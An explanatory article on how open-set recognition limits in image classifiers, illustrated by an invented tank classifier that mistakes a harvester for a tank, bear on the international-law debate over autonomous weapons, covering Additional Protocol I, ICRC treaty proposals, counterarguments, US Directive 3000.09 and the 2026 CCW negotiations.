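# Open-set recognition limits and autonomous targeting decisions

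## How a target classifier decides, and what the law asks before an attack

Open-set recognition is the problem of building a classifier that sorts objects into the categories it has learned and rejects objects that belong to none of them. Most classifiers only sort, assigning whatever a camera or radar picks up to a category on a fixed list chosen by their developers. An app for naming garden birds that works this way will misidentify any bird that isn't on its list. A weapon that uses the same kind of software to find targets can apply the label "tank" to a kind of object its developers never considered.

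Armed forces already have weapons that fire without a person choosing the individual target. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons at the UN for more than a decade, and in September 2026 a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. How much the recognition problem matters to that discussion depends on arithmetic and four treaty provisions.

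### From an image to a percentage

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which multiply and add those numbers through many layers to produce one raw score for each category on a list. During training, developers run labelled pictures through the network and adjust the multipliers a little each time, so that the correct category's score rises above the others.

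A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

Take an invented classifier with three categories: tank, rocket launcher and radar vehicle. A picture of a tank comes in, and the network produces scores of 4, 1 and 0. The powers of e are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing by 58.3 gives about 94% for tank, 5% for rocket launcher and 2% for radar vehicle. (The rounded figures add up to 101%. The exact ones add up to 100%, as softmax probabilities always do.)

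Suppose the classifier now sees a tracked harvester with a long unloading pipe, though its training data contained no farm machines. If the harvester's shape also produces the scores 4, 1 and 0, softmax returns 94% for tank, because the formula uses only the scores. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, trace this fault to the fact that the probabilities of the known categories sum to one, which leaves out every other category. A closed-set classifier must assign every input to a category from its training, so it has to give the harvester one of those labels.

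The 94% is the probability of "tank" given the image *and given that the object belongs to one of the known categories*. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes this second, hidden condition explicit in its notation. The condition is true for a real tank but false for the harvester, so the harvester's 94% measures only how "tank" compares with two other wrong answers.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because only the differences between them affect the result. Subtracting ten from each of the three scores gives −6, −9 and −10, but the percentages stay the same. A picture that fits nothing on the list well can therefore get the same 94% as a picture that fits "tank" closely.

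A classifier may be confident even about a very strange object. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) gives the example of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that separates bicycles from airplanes by drawing a flat boundary between the two groups of training pictures. It labels everything on one side "airplane", and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so an object far from all the training pictures can get the wrong label with very high confidence. Neural networks draw more complicated boundaries, but Sun and Dong describe how they too can give an object of an unknown class a high-confidence label from the known list.

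### New categories and new conditions

For each image, an open-set classifier has to produce the usual probabilities over the known categories and a score for whether the object belongs to any of them. If that score is too low, the classifier answers "none of these". Vaze and colleagues credit Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal statement of the task, in 2013. In open-world recognition, someone also labels the rejected objects, and the system learns them as new categories. A weapon needs only open-set recognition to reject the harvester, but adding "harvester" to its known categories for next time is open-world recognition.

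An object can also look new to a classifier because the conditions are unfamiliar, and confusing this with a new category causes a good deal of trouble. A tank photographed from directly above, or under snow, may look like nothing in the training data, but "tank" is still the right answer. The right answer for the harvester is "none of these", even in perfect light and from a familiar angle. Sun and Dong call the change of conditions "covariate shift" and the new category "semantic shift".

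Out-of-distribution detection aims to flag any input that differs from the training data, whether it belongs to a new category or shows a known object in unfamiliar conditions, such as a tank in snow. A detector is right to flag the snowy tank, but an open-set classifier that rejects it has made an error, because it was trained to recognize tanks. Vaze and colleagues complain that researchers in the two fields test their methods on much the same collections of images, and they built a set of tests specifically around new categories. Otherwise, a method might pick out "new" images by some low-level difference, such as the style of the picture, and its developers would learn little about whether it can tell a harvester from a tank when the same camera has photographed both on the same afternoon.

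Both changes can also occur together, as when an unfamiliar vehicle is under snow. This can easily happen on a battlefield.

### Where to put the threshold

The simplest way to reject unfamiliar objects is to assign no category when the highest softmax probability falls below a fixed rejection threshold. Researchers use this method as the baseline for more elaborate ones.

To see the benefits and drawbacks of a threshold, suppose a developer runs the classifier on 20 known objects (tanks, rocket launchers and radar vehicles) and 10 unfamiliar ones, and records the highest probability for each.

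| Highest probability | Known objects | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10 | 0 |
| 94% | 0 | 1 (the harvester) |
| 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 3 |
| 75% | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 2 |
| 45% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 4 |

With the threshold at 75%, the system accepts 19 of the 20 known objects and 4 of the 10 unfamiliar ones. The false acceptance rate, the share of unfamiliar objects mistaken for a known category, is therefore 40%. To reject the harvester, the developer has to move the threshold above 94%, say to 97%. That lowers the false acceptance rate to zero, but the system then rejects half of the real military vehicles. No threshold accepts all the known objects and rejects all the unfamiliar ones, because the two columns overlap.

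The false acceptance rate depends on the threshold, so a rate reported without one is hard to interpret. Researchers often set the threshold where the system accepts 95% of known objects and report the false acceptance rate there. Papers abbreviate this rate as FPR@95, and "at 95%" is short for "at this threshold". In the invented test, the false acceptance rate at 95% is 40%.

The other common measure, AUROC, does not use a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The 20 known and 10 unfamiliar objects in the table form 200 pairs. The ten known objects at 98% score higher than all ten unfamiliar ones, which accounts for 100 pairs. The five at 90% score higher than every unfamiliar object except the harvester, which adds 45. The four at 75% each score higher than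 six unfamiliar objects, which adds 24, and the one at 45% scores higher than four, which adds 4. The known object therefore scores higher in 173 of the 200 pairs, an AUROC of 86.5%.

The classifier with an AUROC of 86.5% still accepts two in five unfamiliar objects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For a weapon, the false acceptance rate is more relevant than the AUROC, but neither accounts for how many unfamiliar objects are in the area. At these invented rates, in an area with 10 tanks and 200 farm machines, the system would correctly accept nine or ten tanks and wrongly accept about 80 farm machines.

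Choosing the threshold is harder than the table suggests. Developers have plenty of known objects to calibrate with but none of the unfamiliar objects the system will meet, so the choice is based only on knowledge of the known categories, as Mahdavi and Carvalho point out. They add that a good value depends on the operating environment, and that a threshold may reject a known object that looks a little different from its training pictures. A low top probability is also ambiguous, because it can come from a new object or from a half-hidden tank that resembles a rocket launcher. Researchers have tried many other scores and training methods, with mixed results.

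### Weapons that match objects to a profile

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define it in nearly the same words. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that the weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and that a match with a general "target profile" triggers the strike.

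The target profile is the stored description that represents the target. Richard Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and argues that every weapon that finds and strikes targets on its own must have one. The profile can be crude, and some of these weapons need no image classifier. A landmine's profile may be just enough weight on a plate, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down incoming threats, also works without an image classifier, and it searches, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement.

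When a weapon uses a classifier, its target profile becomes something like "the software returns *tank* with a probability of at least 75%". Anything that meets this condition counts as a target, including a harvester misclassified as a tank. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. These targets are military objectives by nature, meaning that they are military in themselves and not only because of their use or location. Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

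Under the characterization that the GGE worked out, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person told it to look for tanks. At the September 2026 session, the Group's Chair explained, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers' purpose. The Chair also distinguished a particular formation that the personnel have themselves identified from a category of objects within which the system determines which ones to engage. A weapon given only a category stays within the characterization. An unfamiliar object can also be mistaken for a target in this case, because a person has approved "tanks" and the software decides which objects are tanks.

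The ICRC calls software that only recommends targets to a person a decision support system, and excludes it from its definition of autonomous weapons. Such a system may well run the same classifier with the same blind spot, but a person still has to act on its recommendation.

### What the Protocol requires

The four provisions come from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions' protection of victims of international armed conflicts.

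Article 36 applies long before any attack. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this weapons review itself. How much a review can establish about objects missing from the training data is a separate and difficult question.

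Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it must take every feasible step to verify that they are attacking a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection. States commonly read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so people can meet this duty of target verification and still misidentify a target. Article 36 (2016), a British NGO with the same name as the treaty provision, emphasizes that the duty binds people. It argues that machines do not apply legal rules, and that a weapon that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles merely carries out a process that a commander anticipated when judging the attack lawful. Lawyers disagree about when the commander must finish verifying if the weapon makes the final selection after activation.

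The other two provisions apply when the facts remain unclear. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) concerns objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, it is presumed not to be. This presumption does not protect every doubtful object, but it does cover a harvester, which normally has a civilian use. Both rules bind the parties to a conflict and the people who attack on their behalf.

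Both presumptions apply only when there is doubt. A soldier who cannot make out the vehicle in the gunsight is in doubt and knows what the law then requires. But when a closed-set classifier returns 94% for the harvester, its output contains nothing that anyone could treat as doubt. A rejection threshold can provide a rough substitute, since "none of these" can serve as an instruction to hold fire. This works only for unfamiliar objects whose scores fall below the threshold.

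The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not. Customary law fills part of the gap because it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and Sari writes that the duty of target verification is also a customary rule. Not every government outside the Protocol will accept that the GGE's formulations restate custom. At the September 2026 session Türkiye, which is not a party, stated for the record that joining the consensus did not mean acknowledging that the text reflects settled customary law, and that each state carries out weapons reviews according to its own obligations.

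### Where "meaningful human control" came from

None of the four provisions mentions human control. The best-known phrase in the debate, "meaningful human control", dates from April 2013, when the NGO Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy. A government minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal so long as the controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 asked the government to say what "control" meant, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

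Its paper gave a preliminary definition, which requires that the operator and those who plan the attack have adequate information, including why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Requiring a reason for each object is strict for a weapon that selects objects from a category, because it selects them after the operator's last action.

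In 2016 the NGO explained that the phrase rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives a signal, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" marks the threshold between that person's role and real control, and the NGO deliberately left it undefined so that states would have to define it. In the same paper, the NGO wrote that users need to know what types of object a weapon will identify as targets, whether or not the commander intends them, but an unfamiliar object is almost by definition missing from any such list.

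States have not defined "meaningful" in a way that satisfies everyone. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, finds that the phrase has yet to produce a clear and enforceable standard. That is a fair criticism of the phrase as a rule, though the NGO had offered it as a way to structure the debate. The GGE text uses "human judgement and control" instead.

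The phrase and the Protocol's duty of verification both assume that a person has made a decision about the thing under attack. Suppose a commander activates a weapon with a "tank" profile over farmland. The commander has decided, perhaps carefully, that tanks in this area during these hours are lawful targets, but has decided nothing about the harvester. The ICRC states that users of such weapons do not choose, and likely will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, and that something other than the intended target may do so. A gunner who mistakes a harvester for a tank has at least looked at that vehicle and judged it, and a court can ask whether the gunner did everything feasible to check. In the commander's case, the developers had no category for the harvester and the commander never considered it, so the weapon may strike something that nobody decided was a target.

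## The case for new binding limits on autonomous weapons

The ICRC's case for a treaty starts from this gap between what a commander decides and what a weapon strikes, because every strike must comply with the law of war. The ICRC accepts that existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons, but it wants new rules because states disagree about which weapons that law forbids, and because it doubts that the law covers every question these weapons raise.

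### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC starts from the premise that people apply the law. States and armed groups are abstractions, so a human being has to determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for the result. Machines can do some of the technical work, but the ICRC rejects the idea that a weapon "decides" anything, because a person always makes the decision to launch it.

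The user of an ordinary guided missile judges one object at a known place and time, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. The ICRC concludes that the user must therefore judge, before activation, all the strikes the weapon could make across the whole area and for as long as it is active, though lawyers differ on the timing. The user must also allow for any reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances. Nobody can do this unless the number of possible strikes is small, so the ICRC wants strict limits on the targets and the surroundings.

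Legal status also often depends on context that a target profile leaves out. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. An hour later it may be carrying ordinary passengers, but its shape and heat will be the same. In a similar example from the ICRC, a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians.

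People are even harder to classify. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look the same to a sensor as one about to raise it and fire. Even governments disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. A soldier who is wounded can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

The user of an autonomous weapon must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the attack. Both depend on where and when the strike happens, which the weapon determines from its sensor data after the user activates it.

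The last step concerns indiscriminate attacks. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits, among other things, attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that users cannot limit effects they cannot anticipate, and compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". In its view, which comes very close to the case of the harvester, a user launches an indiscriminate attack by activating a weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and if so which ones.

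Taken literally, this would rule out most image classifiers over farmland, because nobody can list every object they would misclassify. The ICRC probably does not mean to go that far, since elsewhere in the same paper it asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. The harvester is a problem even on this milder reading, because a commander can foresee farm machines on farmland but not which of them the software will classify as tanks. Without a measured false acceptance rate for such machines, there is little basis for calling the risk small.

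### Two prohibitions and a restriction

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It names weapons that incorporate machine learning, along with certain swarms, as likely examples.

It is unclear how much this prohibition would cover. In its legal analysis, the ICRC is most concerned about machine-learning systems whose functioning can change after an attack has begun. But developers can freeze a classifier before deployment, and a frozen classifier that misidentifies an image of a harvester will make the same mistake each time it is given that image. Its users may still have had no way to predict the mistake. A prohibition limited to weapons that keep learning would not cover this classifier, and one broad enough to cover it by banning all machine learning in target selection would also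 ban much of what armed forces are now investing in.

The second proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The wording in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", and any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words echo the definition of an anti-personnel mine. States first restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, requiring fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. Most states decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997. The ICRC also points to blinding laser weapons, which states banned before anyone had fielded them, as proof that early bans work best.

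The comparison with mines is imperfect, because a classifier can look for a uniform or a rifle, whereas a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. But many of the ICRC's examples involve soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and recognizing a uniform does not reveal either condition. Its working paper adds that police forces might adopt autonomous weapons and that criminals or terrorists might acquire them.

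For autonomous weapons it would not ban, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military objectives by nature. It would also limit the duration, area and number of strikes, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require, as far as feasible, that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off. Whether those safeguards would catch a misidentified harvester depends on how they work in practice.

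One reason to restrict the targets is that a tank, unlike a requisitioned bus, seldom changes its legal status between activation and strike. The ICRC adds that such objects are "typically far more easily distinguishable" from civilian ones. It gives the example of a weapon that responds to an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, and that a merchant ship is less likely to trigger. This second reason is an empirical claim about sensors and software, which the ICRC supports with examples rather than measurements. The claim is plausible for submarines but would need testing for tracked vehicles at the edge of a field.

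The GGE's draft of summer 2026 prohibited using these weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited, which met part of the ICRC's first proposal. The ICRC also asked for a ban on targeting people and a restriction to military objectives by nature. The draft did not include the ban, and negotiators had removed the restriction, which earlier drafts included. The ICRC still endorsed the draft, including its requirement of human judgement and control, as a sufficient basis for starting treaty negotiations.

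### Arguments that start from the software

In a book chapter from about 2019, Joshua Hughes, then a doctoral candidate in law at Lancaster University, asked whether armed forces could lawfully use deep learning for automatic target recognition. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data.

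According to Hughes, deep-learning algorithms do not understand context, and people find it nearly impossible to follow how the algorithms reach an output. As a result, an algorithm can appear to work as intended when it does not. Hughes notes that algorithms often rely on the wrong characteristics of their input.

This could happen with the invented tank classifier if the network has learned to respond to a long tube above a pair of tracks. It may pass every test that contains only tanks, rocket launchers and radar vehicles, and its developers would then have no reason to look further. The harvester with its unloading pipe would expose the fault, but only if the tests included it.

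According to Hughes, operators, commanders and the lawyers who review the weapon all have legal duties that are hard to carry out without knowing what the software responds to. Hughes accepts that lawful use is possible in some very narrow circumstances, but finds a significant risk that the software would select unlawful targets. Hughes concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning for target recognition unless developers can make explainable algorithms that understand the context of targeting decisions.

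That "unless" makes the objection conditional, and part of it is dated. Hughes dismissed the methods then available for adapting a trained network to a new environment, saying they worked only with simple data. Computer vision has advanced considerably since then, so that judgment needs checking against newer results. The legal half of the argument depends much less on when it was made.

Some AI developers have made similar claims about their own products. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted it to drop its restrictions and permit use for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, the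 undersecretary of war, called Amodei a liar with a God complex and accused him of wanting to control the US military personally.

Amodei's statement offers only limited support for the treaty. He wrote in the same passage that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable. An objection based on unreliability no longer applies once the systems are reliable enough. His statement also concerned the large general-purpose models of early 2026, while a weapon may well use a much smaller classifier trained for a single task.

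OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. OpenAI (2026) rules out three uses of its technology, including directing autonomous weapons. The contract language published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* is narrower. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control", so the bar depends on rules that governments are still arguing over. OpenAI added that it would run its models only in the cloud, and not on devices in the field where such weapons might use them.

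### If the classifier never made a mistake

Hypothetical software with perfect recognition helps separate the arguments. It would correctly identify every object in its known categories and label everything else "none of these", so it would never classify a harvester as a tank.

Much of the argument about blind firing would then no longer apply, at least to this part of the weapon, because the user would know that only tanks could trigger a strike. Hughes's demand for explanations would also be less urgent, although a weapons reviewer would still need reason to believe that the software was as good as its makers said.

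Even perfect recognition of categories would not solve the problem of the requisitioned bus, because it is a bus on both journeys and the software would classify it correctly each time. Nor would it distinguish soldiers from fleeing civilians who are driving the same model of truck. It also would not protect a soldier trying to surrender, or the families in an apartment building next to a correctly identified tank. The case against targeting people therefore barely depends on open-set recognition, and the same is true of the fears about police use and proliferation.

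Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, avoids most of the problem of context because the status of these targets is stable. The main remaining risk is misrecognition. A weapon limited to tanks does not have to determine what a bus is being used for, but it must still distinguish a tank from an unfamiliar object such as a harvester. Unfamiliar objects therefore matter more for the weapons the ICRC would allow than for those it would ban for targeting people.

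### What the states agreed in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the GGE works, began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The treaty's 128 parties could turn these proposals into law, but they proceed by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

Around 100 countries support binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist was slightly more cautious, reporting 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New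 Zealand and Panama led the group. The UN secretary-general and the pope have also called for binding rules.

Even more governments are willing to support something less definite. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty does.

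Early in the week, a clear majority at the conference backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was then weakened. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, "protocol" had become "an instrument", but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 that morning, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and omitted "prohibitions and restrictions".

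The GGE has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but states put off deciding whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The agreed formula neither requires nor excludes any of the ICRC's three proposals.

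Løvold concludes that states serious about legal limits will have to pursue them outside the CCW, and some observers and former officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider doing so. The obvious model is the 1997 mine ban. Its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW and got the complete prohibition they wanted, but several major military powers never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could include everything the ICRC asks for, but the United States, Russia and Israel would be free to stay out of it.

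## The case for existing law, testing and commanders' judgement

Treaty opponents' best argument is that the legality of each attack depends on its circumstances, and the law of war has never required a weapon to recognize everything it might encounter. This argument does not depend on a classifier always recognizing a harvester. Commanders must understand a weapon's errors well enough to use it only where those errors are acceptable, as they already must with artillery.

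The arithmetic of false acceptance supports this up to a point. The hypothetical tank classifier that would wrongly accept about 80 of 200 farm machines would, with the same software, accept only about two of five, and none in an empty desert. A commander who knows both the false-acceptance rate and the area can refuse to use the weapon over farmland at harvest time and still use it in the desert.

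### Lawful and unlawful uses of the same weapon

Nathan Wood, who researches the ethics and laws of war at Hamburg University of Technology, bases his argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) on the duty to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets and to attack only military targets. He points out that this duty binds combatants, not their equipment. No rule requires a rifle or a grenade to make this distinction, and neither is able to.

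Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. But Wood argues that nearly every operation includes some area where a commander could lawfully use an autonomous weapon, so the principle of distinction can rule out particular uses but "cannot underpin any blanket prohibitions". This argument is stronger against campaigners who want to ban all autonomous weapons than against the ICRC, which wants to ban only some.

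Wood discusses a mistake very like the one in the harvester case. Some anti-tank weapons detect vehicles by sound or ground vibration, and they may strike construction or farm machinery. Wood accepts this but denies that it makes the weapon unlawful. Using it near such machines could still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the military advantage outweighs the risk to civilians. Otherwise, the commander has broken the law by choosing the wrong weapon for the place.

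Wood also considers an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, and Wood stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognizes uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone and must choose it over the bomb, since Article 57 requires attackers to minimize incidental harm to civilians.

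The obvious objection is that the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near a target, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks. The drone executes a process, and the commander directs it at the command centre with the same intention as with the bomb. If the attack were unlawful because the drone distinguishes civilians poorly, using the bomb would be worse, because it can't distinguish them at all.

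This reply is persuasive for the command centre but less so for farmland. In the city, a person identifies a particular building as a military objective before the drone takes off. Over farmland, the commander has approved only the category "tank", and only the classifier's output links the harvester to a military objective. The commander in the city also knows about the mops, presumably because someone tested the drone on them, but nobody has tested the tank classifier on harvesters.

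Wood's standard allows for this difference. Wood asks whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission", and less predictable systems will have fewer lawful uses. A classifier with an unknown false acceptance rate for farm machines should then have very few lawful uses around farms. Wood and the ICRC hold similar views here, though Wood would leave the decision to the commander and the ICRC would set limits by treaty.

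### Comparing the weapon with people

The ICRC's examples of surrendering and wounded soldiers look like weaker objections to autonomous weapons if the standard is what a human combatant could do in the same position. A pilot strafing a trench has almost no way to see who is already wounded, and Wood notes that the law does not expect a pilot to know what an infantryman in the trench would know. Under the "Rendulic Rule", which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

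Surrender must also be clear to give a soldier legal protection. Wood argues that software can recognize raised hands and discarded weapons, and that some autonomous platforms already do. In wars where fighters wear no uniform, soldiers often cannot identify them either, so they must hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. Wood thinks designers could often make a weapon wait for the same evidence, such as a person aiming a gun at friendly troops.

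It would be a mistake to reject a weapon for errors that the alternative would make more often. If, hypothetically, an autonomous weapon struck the wrong vehicle in 2% of its attacks and gunners did so in 5%, banning the weapon would lead to more civilian deaths. Wood makes this kind of comparison by argument, without giving measured error rates for autonomous weapons or gunners, so it remains open which make more errors.

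An average error rate can also hide mistakes that a whole fleet shares. Two gunners will probably not misidentify all the same vehicles, but every copy of a frozen classifier has the same weaknesses. If it mistakes harvesters for targets, the whole fleet may strike them until somebody notices.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has made much of this approach official policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

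Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that shoot at equipment to defend ships or bases against sudden attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, because an operator selects the individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model normally needs the officials' approval.

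The officials must verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets". Testing must be realistic and include an adversary who adapts. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended environment take it outside the earlier approval. Approval for use in a desert would therefore not automatically extend to farmland, which fits the argument that the place matters.

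Under the directive's definitions, a strike on the harvester would be an "unintended engagement", and unanticipated situations on the battlefield are among the causes of failure. The Pentagon aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, not to minimise risk at all, since a weapon that never fired would do that. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

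Testers must also confirm that people can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Such reprogramming resembles the last step of open-world recognition. It could protect the second harvester, but only after the first had exposed the fault.

### When a weapon must stop or ask

One rule in the directive closely resembles a rejection option. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input.

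An open-set classifier that outputs "none of these" likewise offers an alternative to going ahead, and designers can use that output to send the decision back to a person. A weapon needs only a clock and a satellite receiver to detect that it has run out of time or left its area, but it needs some form of open-set recognition to detect that an object belongs to no known category. The directive does not require weapons to have this capability.

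Suppose a commander allows two hours over ten square kilometres, and the developers have set the rejection threshold at 75%. If the weapon is still tracking a tank when the two hours end, the directive requires it to stop or request operator input. If a vehicle scores 45%, the weapon holds fire because of the developers' threshold, which the directive does not mention. The harvester scores 94%, well inside the area and with an hour left, so the weapon detects no problem and neither stops nor requests input.

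The rule could be read more broadly, because it also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A commander might forbid strikes near farm buildings, or designers might make the weapon stop whenever it meets an unfamiliar vehicle. But the second constraint would require the weapon to detect unfamiliar vehicles, which is the original problem. The directive comes closest to requiring such detection in its "Governable" principle, under which AI should have the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". A rejection threshold would be one of many ways to comply.

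Asking also requires a working radio link. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator can only stop.

### Pressure to revise the directive

The text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public reissue, so the January 2023 version still seems to be in force.

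The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also for rigorous testing and robust systems. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which comes closer to the problem of unfamiliar objects than the directive does. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would mitigate them if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

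Congress has also required the Pentagon to report any waiver under the directive within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June emphasizes human judgement while largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. The bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it does not detail what human judgement would look like.

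Internal safeguards also need staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. The vacancies reduce confidence that a well-written directive will work as intended, but they do not show that weapons testing is poor, because other offices do that testing.

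### The United States, Russia and Türkiye

At the Review Conference in November 2026, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Jurist reported that Russia argued the existing law of war already governs autonomous technologies. Russia also cited an earlier working paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The conference left open whether any new instrument will be binding.

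Türkiye objected to treating human control as a new legal standard. According to the United Nations transcript of the September session, it said that the references to control and human judgement in the GGE text set no standard beyond the existing law of war. It also said that they do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye opposes a legally binding instrument and wants any document to remain a framework that records where states agree.

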